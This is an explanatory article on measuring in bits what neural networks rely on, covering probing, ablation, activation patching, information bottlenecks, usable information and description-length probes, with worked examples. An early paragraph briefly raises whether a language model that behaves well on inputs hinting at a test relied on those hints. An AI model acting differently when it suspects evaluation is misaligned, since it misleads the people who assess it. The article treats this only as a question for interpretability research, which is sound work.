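# Measuring in bits what a neural network relies on: description-length probes, information bottlenecks and rate-distortion analysis

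## What does it mean to count the bits a model relies on?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers are called activations, and the list a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Engineers don't choose what the activations stand for, because training determines it. Interpretability researchers study how these networks work inside, and they try to find out after training which properties of the input a representation carries and which of those properties determine the output.

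It is easy to be wrong about which features of its input a network relies on. A classifier may label a photograph "locomotive" because of the locomotive or because of the rails beneath it. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restricting the Flow* that when an explanation method highlights the rails, either the network works in an unexpected way or the explanation is inaccurate, and there is no ground truth to show which. Similarly, when a language model behaves well on an input that contains hints of a test, it may be unclear whether the model relied on those hints. Several methods address such questions by measuring, in bits, how much information about a feature a network holds, passes on or needs. Judging these methods requires knowing what a bit measures and what it means for a network to rely on something.

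### Bits as surprise and as length

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information in bits, a word he took from J. W. Tukey. The measure is logarithmic, so amounts of information add. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and N switches, which have 2^N joint positions, store N bits. When outcomes differ in probability, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, often called its surprise. The textbook chapter *Information Theory* uses a shuffled deck as an example. Learning that a card is a heart gives 2 bits (one suit in four), and learning that it is the three of spades gives about 5.7 bits (one card in 52).

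Entropy is the average surprise of a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is also a length, the smallest average number of bits per flip needed to record a long run of flips without loss, so a thousand flips of the nine-in-ten coin take about 469 bits.

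That figure assumes a code designed for the right coin. If the flips follow a distribution p and the code suits another distribution q, the average length is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

A code designed for a fair coin costs 1 bit per flip on any coin. On the nine-in-ten coin it therefore wastes 0.53 bits per flip. The waste is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

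The divergence is not symmetric. If we make the opposite mistake and record a fair coin with the biased coin's code, we use 1.74 bits per flip, 0.74 more than necessary.

Cross-entropy is also the loss that engineers usually minimise when they train a classifier, and Toussaint (2024) concludes in *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy, and ML as Minimal Description Length* that a classifier that predicts labels better also compresses them better. The codelength of a set of labels y, given inputs x and a predictive model p, is the sum −Σ log₂ p(y|x) over the examples. A correct label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if the model gave it 0.1.

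One more quantity links two variables. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. This equals the waste computed above because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the odds one should give after the report (nine to one) and the odds before it (even).

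Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". His formulas use only the probabilities of messages, so they don't measure whether or how the receiver uses a message.

### Encoded, decodable and used

Saying that a neural network "has" information about a feature can mean several things, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines each separately. A representation *encodes* a feature if the mutual information between the two exceeds zero by some margin. The feature is *decodable* if some predictor from a stated family recovers it from the representation with an error below a stated tolerance. The network *uses* the feature if intervening to set it to different values changes the distribution of outputs.

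The usual predictor is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The model stays frozen while the probe is trained.

A toy network shows how much the definitions can differ. Each input is a picture of one circle or square, colored red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. Its representation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The rest of the network uses only the first number to output "circle" or "square".

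The representation has 1 bit of mutual information with shape and 1 bit with colour. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability, learns to predict either one without error. No measurement on the representation alone can distinguish the two features. But the network's answer flips when the red circle becomes a red square and not when it becomes a blue circle, so the network does not use colour, even though colour is encoded and decodable. Su and Zhang prove that decodability does not imply use. In their construction, which has the same form, a classifier outputs the sign of one variable while its representation also holds a second, independent variable.

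The same two numbers encode whether a figure belongs to the group "red circle or blue square", but a linear probe cannot decode this feature. The two numbers have the same sign for figures in the group and opposite signs for the rest, so they fully determine the answer, and the mutual information is again 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two numbers tracks whether their signs agree. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, which gives a code length of 1 bit per label and saves nothing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) builds on usable information, or V-information, which counts only the information that predictors from a chosen family V can extract. For linear predictors, it is zero here.

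A common defence of probing, that it can at least rule features out, holds for mutual information but not for any single family of probes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states the argument that a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its representations, so extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use. This rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that later computation cannot restore information lost at an earlier stage. But a network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may use a pattern that a linear probe misses, such as whether two signs agree.

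Measuring the information in the output doesn't show which features the network uses either, because use depends on what would happen if a feature were different, and joint frequencies alone don't determine that. Suppose that nine circles in ten are red and nine squares in ten are blue. The toy network's answer now carries 0.53 bits about colour, although colour still has no effect on it. If the features are independent, as they were originally, a network that answers whether the two numbers agree uses both shape and colour, yet its output carries zero bits about either one taken alone.

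The problem predates language models and is not limited to them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recall that neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same gap in trained networks, where probes could decode linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task.

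### Changing the network to see what happens

The direct way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is a causal intervention, which means changing an input or an activation and observing the output. Three kinds of intervention recur in this literature.

*Ablation* removes an activation or a feature. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several variants, which replace it with zero, a mean, a random value or a value resampled from another input. In the toy network, setting the colour number to zero changes no answer. Setting the shape number to zero is harder to interpret. That number is always +1 or −1 on real pictures, so the answer now depends on how the network handles a value that never normally occurs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, includes a warning about zero ablation for this reason.

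*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so the inserted value is one the network really computes. Copying the shape number from a run on a square into a run on a circle makes the toy network output "square". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions, noising and denoising. Noising inserts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore it.

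*Concept erasure* edits representations so that a class of probes can no longer decode a feature. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier for the feature, projects out the directions that classifier relied on, and repeats until no linear classifier does appreciably better than guessing the most common label. In the toy network, one round removes colour without changing any of the network's answers.

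Interventions can also be misleading because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't use the component.

### Three things to count

An intervention measures a change in output, whereas bit-counting methods measure an amount of information. These methods fall into three families according to what the bits encode.

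Description-length probing counts the bits needed to send labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the representations and the labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice sends Bob the labels in a code based on a probe. Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it, directly or indirectly. A feature that only an elaborate probe can recover therefore has a long description even when that probe is accurate.

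Information bottleneck attribution counts the bits that pass through a noisy channel. Schulz and colleagues add noise to one layer of a trained image classifier without changing its weights. They tune the noise at each location to keep the classification correct while penalizing every bit that passes through. The bits that still pass through at each location form a map over the image.

Rate-distortion analysis asks for the fewest bits that keep an error below a limit. With X̂ for the compressed version of X, and D for the largest average error one will accept, the quantity is

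R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all compressions with average error at most D

Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the rate-distortion function for coin flips. For a fair coin, R(D) = 1 − H(D), where D is the fraction of flips the record may get wrong and H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect record needs 1 bit per flip. A record that may be wrong one time in ten needs 0.53 bits, and one time in four, 0.19. If it may be wrong half the time, it needs no bits, because guessing is right half the time. These are limits for very long sequences. When only two flips are compressed together, an error rate of one in four takes 0.5 bits per flip instead of 0.19.

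For a network, the analyst also has to choose which error to limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares two versions. One limits the loss in the network's task performance, and the other limits the error in reconstructing its activations and uses a measure of sparsity in place of the rate. The toy network shows that the choice matters a good deal.

| What the bits pay for | Shape | Colour |
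|---|---|---|
| Labels: saving per label with a linear probe, before the cost of the probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noisy channel: bits let through by an ideal bottleneck with a small charge per bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Compression with no error in the representation | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Compression with no error in the output | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The bit count for colour drops to zero only when the calculation includes the network's own output. Even then, Schulz and colleagues claim only that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction. They concede that the network might still use information from that region when no noise is added.

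### The appeal of an absolute unit

One reason to measure in bits is that accuracies and heatmap scores are hard to compare. A probe with 90% accuracy has extracted 0.53 bits if circles and squares are equally common and its errors fall evenly on both. If 90% of the figures are circles, a probe that always outputs "circle" is also 90% accurate but has extracted no information. Heatmap scores often have no unit, and Schulz and colleagues offer bits as "an absolute frame of reference" for them.

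Mutual information also does not depend on how a network encodes a feature. If we multiply the colour number by a thousand, or mix the two numbers reversibly, the activations change but the representation still carries exactly 1 bit about colour. In principle, a researcher could therefore use the same unit to compare different layers or models, saying for example that an early layer carries 0.9 bits about some feature and a late layer 0.2, or that one model needs twice as many bits as another for the same task.

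This comparability is easy to achieve in the toy network because we know its four inputs and their probabilities. In a real network, researchers have to estimate the quantities from samples, using a particular probe or kind of noise, and the number of bits they report depends partly on that choice.

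## Why can the information inside a network not simply be read off?

For most networks, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or a constant that training does not change. To get an informative number, an analyst has to add noise, restrict the decoder by choosing a probe, or fix how much error to accept. This would be true even with perfect knowledge of the weights and unlimited data.

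### Infinite or constant

The toy network's activations take only the values +1 and −1, but real activations are usually treated as continuous, and a continuous number can hold unlimited information. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and a neuron halves it. Doubling the activation recovers every binary digit of the input, and each digit carries 1 bit, so the mutual information between input and activation is infinite. It would still be infinite if the neuron divided the input by a million and no later layer responded to the tiny differences between activations.

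When the inputs come from a finite list, the information a layer carries about them is finite, but it usually stays constant during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers activation functions that always increase, such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With these functions, almost any choice of weights gives different inputs different activations, so a layer's activations identify the input exactly. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, the layer carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits both before and after training. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this result to some other functions, but not to the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can therefore give different inputs the same activations.

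This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, in a graph called the information plane. During training, information about the input first rose and then fell, and they proposed that this compression explains why networks perform well on new data. They obtained finite, changing numbers by sorting each tanh activation into one of 30 equal bins.

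Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the plot and then replaced tanh with ReLU, and the compression disappeared. They explain the difference with a single tanh neuron that multiplies its input by a weight. As the weight grows from zero, the activations spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every input lands in the top or bottom bin, so the binned activation carries only about 1 bit, even though the neuron still gives different inputs different activations. When they spaced the bins differently, most layers of the tanh network stopped compressing. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

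Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the binned plots tracked clustering, in which training moves inputs of the same class closer together until they share bins. Clustering is a real change in the network, but it doesn't lose information. Researchers still disagree about how common compression is. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the two-phase account, cites later studies that found compression in ReLU networks with other estimators. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids estimation by analysing quantized networks, whose activations take only a limited number of values. Even at low precision, the larger networks lost no information and so showed no compression.

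Adding noise also makes the number finite, but it sacrifices the independence from coding that made bits attractive as a unit. Saxe and colleagues show this with a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten leaves the output unchanged. If the input X is Gaussian with variance 1, the hidden activation is X/c, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise of variance σ², the information is

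I = ½ log₂(1 + 1/(c²σ²))

With σ = 0.1, this gives 3.3 bits for c = 1 and 0.5 bits for c = 10, although the two networks compute the same function. The second network's output is X again, so adding the same amount of noise there gives 3.3 bits. The output then seems to carry more information than the hidden layer that produced it, which is impossible for true mutual information. This happens because the noise the analyst adds to the hidden layer never reaches the output. Information bottleneck attribution also adds noise to a finished network, so it too requires a choice of noise scale.

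Goldfeld and colleagues instead make noise part of the network, both in training and in use, so the information is a finite property of the network itself. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors. Networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 made 50, 51 and 2,200. Measuring the information still took a lot of computation. In one experiment, they needed 4 billion samples for their theorem to guarantee an estimation error below about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

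The analyst therefore has to compromise by adding noise either after training, which tests the model under conditions it was not trained for, or during training, which produces a different model (Murphy, 2026, *From independent patches to coordinated attention*).

### A representation cannot hold more than its input

Asking about a label instead of the whole input removes the infinity, because a representation cannot carry more information about a label than the label's own entropy. However, a different problem appears. Let T be the label, S the input and R a representation computed from S alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

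I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. In principle one could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality holds in both directions, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same would be true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it kept sentences distinct. The amount of information a perfect, unrestricted probe measures therefore depends only on the language, not on the model.

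Pimentel and colleagues also reject the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's cross-entropy equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a KL divergence that measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true distribution. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however large, therefore gives the best estimate of mutual information.

Pimentel and colleagues tested this on parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the label has an entropy of 3.61 bits per word, and their best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, left 0.39 bits, only 0.16 more. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText 0.23, so BERT seemed to contain less information about the label. But under the researchers' assumption, BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT cannot contain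 less. Its vectors were just harder for the probes to learn from. The researchers conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, but they do not attempt one.

The argument is sound for mutual information, but it doesn't make probing pointless. It shows that mutual information with an unlimited decoder is the wrong quantity for studying what a model relies on, because later layers can't use a fact that only inverting BERT would reveal.

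### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer usable information as a replacement. Each predictor f in the chosen family V takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and returns probabilities for the label y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average codelength that any predictor in the family can reach:

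H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Usable information is the saving due to seeing the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must also allow predictors to ignore their input, so that the saving is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Linear predictors extract 0 bits about "red circle or blue square" from the toy network's two activations, a and b. Suppose another layer computes |a + b|, which is 2 for red circles and blue squares and 0 for the other figures. A linear predictor can extract the full 1 bit from this number, although the extra layer leaves the mutual information unchanged.

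Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plaintext from the ciphertext, but a language-processing program can predict almost nothing from the ciphertext until someone decrypts it. They describe gains from processing, such as decryption, as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

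Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so X may carry much more usable information about Y than Y carries about X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition to compare representations, and notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

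This measures how easily information can be extracted, but the result depends on V, the family of functions allowed to extract it. For interpretability, the natural family would be the functions that the network's later layers can compute. Linear probes may be less powerful than those layers, and large probes may be more powerful. Even with a good choice of V, the measure shows only that a feature can be decoded, not that the network uses it.

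Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the decoder's running time and also separate what it can learn from what looks random to it. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they take the program P* with the smallest total of

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average code length of the data under that program. For P*, the first term is called *epiplexity*, the structure that the observer can learn, and the second is called *time-bounded entropy*, the part that stays unpredictable.

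A pseudorandom generator shows how far entropy for an observer limited to efficient computation can differ from Shannon entropy. The generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a long string no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. If a 128-bit seed yields a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer the entropy is close to the full million bits, while epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn from the data, stays close to a small constant.

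They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Each input was a random row of 64 cells, and the target was the row 48 steps later. The input determines the target, so the Shannon entropy of the target given the input is zero for every rule. But the models learned one rule almost at once, made no progress on another, and improved slowly and steadily on a third. By the new measures, the first rule produced little information of either kind, the second produced nothing but apparent randomness, and the third produced a mixture of both, with high epiplexity.

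Finzi and colleagues designed these measures to compare datasets, not to find what a trained network uses. But when they measure labels given inputs, they add the length of a predictor to the codelength of the labels, as description-length probing does. Their count can also depend heavily on the procedure. One of their two methods for estimating a program's length from a training run typically gives a figure several times larger than the other, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

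### What a sample can show

In practice, an analyst does not know the probabilities and has only a limited sample from which to establish a lower bound on the number of bits a layer carries. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from such a sample without assumptions about the distribution.

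The proof relies on the birthday paradox. Suppose that 10,000 draws of a variable are all different. The variable might have infinitely many values, but a variable with 100 million equally likely values would also produce no repeats about 61% of the time, and its entropy is only 26.6 bits. A lower bound on entropy that must hold for every distribution therefore cannot go much higher than this. Since mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, a similar ceiling applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

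McAllester and Stratos prove that N samples can certify at most 2 ln N + 5 nats of mutual information, or about 34 bits for 10,000 samples (a nat is 1.44 bits). They also prove that lower bounds on KL divergence can certify at most ln N nats, which gives the more commonly quoted 13 bits for the same sample size. This lower limit applies to mutual information if the analyst knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample each variable separately, a setting they call awkward. Because both limits grow only logarithmically with sample size, certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples even under the more generous one.

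The ceiling matters for measuring all the information a layer carries about an image or document. It hardly matters for most probing, because a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy and a part-of-speech label has 3 or 4 bits. In those cases, the main uncertainty is how far the probe falls short of the best possible one.

Upper bounds on entropy are much easier to obtain. Any predictive model's average codelength on fresh data estimates its cross-entropy, which is never below the true entropy. If no label's codelength exceeds 10 bits, 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate the cross-entropy to within 0.14 bits with 95% confidence. When the label's entropy is known, subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from it gives a lower bound on mutual information, so apart from sampling error, a probe never overestimates that information.

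If both entropies are estimated with models, their difference can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos nevertheless recommend this approach when the mutual information is large. In a synthetic test with a true value of 153 bits, it gave 150. Contrastive predictive coding, an estimator that cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, gave 7 bits with batches of 128. On real text, the difference of entropies gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure must be an estimation error.

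Noisy bottlenecks usually overestimate information, unlike probes, which tend to underestimate it. They measure information by a KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution, which, as Murphy notes, is an upper bound on the information that passes through. If a probe finds 0.4 bits about a feature and a bottleneck gives 0.6 bits for transmitting it, the true value could be 0.5.

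## How does description-length probing work?

A probe can predict randomly assigned labels with high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

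Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word at three layers. Layer 0 depends only on the word itself, whereas layers 1 and 2 also reflect the rest of the sentence. At layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted the real tags with 97.3% accuracy and the random tags with 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call this 4.5-point difference the probe's *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

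To fix this, they searched for probe settings with high selectivity. For part-of-speech tags, limiting hidden layers to 10 units worked, as did training on fewer sentences. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not work consistently.

However, selectivity can be hard to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the best. The researchers conclude that the representation, and not just the probe,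 may contribute to success on random tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, and recent versions target the specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning make activation patching succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

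### The online code

Voita and Titov still use probes, but they measure how many bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the representations. The total includes the bits needed to convey the probe. Without a probe, sending n labels from K equally likely classes takes n log₂ K bits. Voita and Titov use two codes, which account for the probe in different ways.

The *online code* never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, training procedure and random seed, and they divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block uncompressed. Both then train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure on the same data, they end up with identical probes. Alice encodes the second block using this probe's predictions, and Bob decodes it. They train again on both blocks, use the new probe for the third block, and continue until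 Bob has every label. The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes", and the probe improves as follows:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
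|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 150 |

The message takes 390 bits instead of 1,000. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels needs 0.2 bits per label. If Bob had that probe from the start, 200 bits would be enough, so the other 190 bits are needed because he has to learn it along the way. Voita and Titov treat this difference as the size of the probe, although Alice never sends its weights.

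If we plot bits per label against the number of labels seen, the online codelength is the area under the curve. Probes trained on two representations can therefore end up equally accurate but have very different codelengths, because one needs many more examples to reach that accuracy.

The online code is easy to compute because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of a dataset. Voita and Titov split the data into blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100%, so the last probe is trained on half the labels and encodes the other half. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes a time-series model with a variant in which the probe keeps learning from new batches mixed with older samples instead of being retrained from scratch.

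### The variational code

The *variational code* does send the probe. The simplest version has two parts, the probe's weights and then the labels encoded with that probe:

L = L(weights) − Σ log₂ p(y|x)

A weight is a real number, so Alice has to round it. Before seeing any labels, she and Bob agree on a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights. If the prior has density α at a weight and she rounds to steps of size ε, that weight takes about −log₂(αε) bits to send. Every extra binary digit of precision adds one bit per weight, or two million bits for a probe with two million weights.

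Most weights don't need much precision, however. In the variational code, Alice describes each weight by a distribution β, which is wide if the exact value hardly matters and narrow if it does. The total becomes

L_var = D(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)]

where the average runs over weights drawn from β. The first term, the KL divergence between β and the prior, is the cost of the probe. The second is the cost of the labels.

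The bits-back argument explains why a vague weight takes fewer bits to describe, even though Alice still has to send a particular value. She can use the bits of another message to determine which value she draws from β. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β and recover that message from the value she drew. Those bits therefore don't count towards the length of the probe's description.

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight has to be near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 3.3 bits to the codelength. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 6.6 bits. If the probe works equally well with any value that the prior would produce, β can equal the prior, and the weight adds nothing. A large probe can therefore have a short codelength, because only the weights that it needs add bits.

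Alice and Bob choose the best β from a limited family, usually one that treats all weights as independent. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, the result is an upper bound on the description length. The bound also depends on the prior. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so training also shows how large a probe the task needs. Starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the probe for real tags at ELMo's layer 1 shrank to 55 and 35 neurons, while the probe for random tags shrank to 272 and 260.

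### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov measured both codes on 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank, English text that linguists tagged by hand. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Codelengths in the table are in kilobits, and each pair gives the value for the real tags first and the value for the random tags second.

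| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code | Ratio | Variational code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 1.7 | 163 / 267 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 5.4 | 85 / 470 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 6.2 | 103 / 612 | 5.9 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. This is possible because layer 0 ignores context. A word's vector identifies the word, and the word determines its random tag, but the vector can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The random tags still have longer codelengths, because learning thousands of unrelated word–tag pairs takes many more examples than learning a general pattern. Voita and Titov describe these codelengths as at least twice as long as those for the real tags, which is true at layers 1 and 2 but not at layer 0.

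The tags would take about 5.2 million bits uncompressed. The online code at layer 1 is about 53 times shorter, or roughly 0.1 bits per word. Some of this compression doesn't depend on ELMo, because some tags are much more common than others and a code could exploit that without any representation.

The best layer also depends on the measure used. Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, but layer 2 has the highest ratio to the control. The random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, probably because word identity is harder to read from the higher layer. This raises the ratio even though the real tags are also harder to learn. Hewitt and Liang likewise found higher selectivity but slightly lower accuracy at layer 2. Because the ratio partly measures how accessible word identity is, the codelength of the real tags is the better guide for comparing layers.

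Codelengths were also more stable than accuracies. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another, while the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The size of the gap in codelength depended on the probe. At layer 1, the online code for real tags varied only between 87 and 96 kilobits, while the code for random tags varied between 477 and 790 kilobits and was longest for the smallest probes, which have trouble memorising so many words.

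A second comparison replaced all the weights above ELMo's layer 0 with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the online code took 462 kilobits at layer 0, 294 at a random layer above it, and 192 at the trained layer 1. The random layer, which mixes in neighbouring words at random, therefore gave more than half of the trained layer's reduction. For identifying types of phrase, it gave only about an eighth. The two codes disagreed in one case, at layer 2 on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

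### How much of the advantage comes from the test data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that accuracy failed largely because of the datasets. They examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe classifies one or two stretches of text from their representations alone. Many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. A rule that looked up the remembered label got 97% of the Penn Treebank test items right, but only 3% on a dataset of relations between nouns.

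They then removed the items that this rule could answer and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On the remaining Penn Treebank items, a linear probe was 83% accurate with the trained model and 25% with the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 84% and 49%. Most other datasets showed a similar gap. So once the memorised items were gone, accuracy was usually enough to distinguish trained from random networks, without measuring codelengths.

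Trained models did not always do clearly better than random ones. On a set of difficult pronoun problems, a linear probe on BERT scored 48% with the trained model and 50% with the random one. When the task was to decide whether two words in Penn Treebank text are grammatically linked, a linear probe showed a difference of only about one point between trained and random BERT, and no difference for the related model RoBERTa.

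Ray Choudhury and Kalra add a theoretical objection. For a simple probe with p weights and a large number n of labels, a standard approximation says that describing the probe takes about (p/2) log₂ n bits. This number depends only on the size of the probe and the dataset, so it would be the same for a trained and a random network. Any difference in codelength would then come from how well the probe fits the labels.

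However, this approximation doesn't fit the results in Voita and Titov's appendix. Their smallest probe has one hidden layer of 50 units and about 53,000 weights. With 950,028 labels, the formula gives about 530,000 bits for the model alone, but the measured online code at layer 1 was about 90,000 bits for the model and labels together. The formula assumes that the data determine every weight precisely, but most weights here evidently needed little or no precision. The pruned probes also show that the number of bits needed to describe the model can differ greatly between tasks, even when the probes start at the same size.

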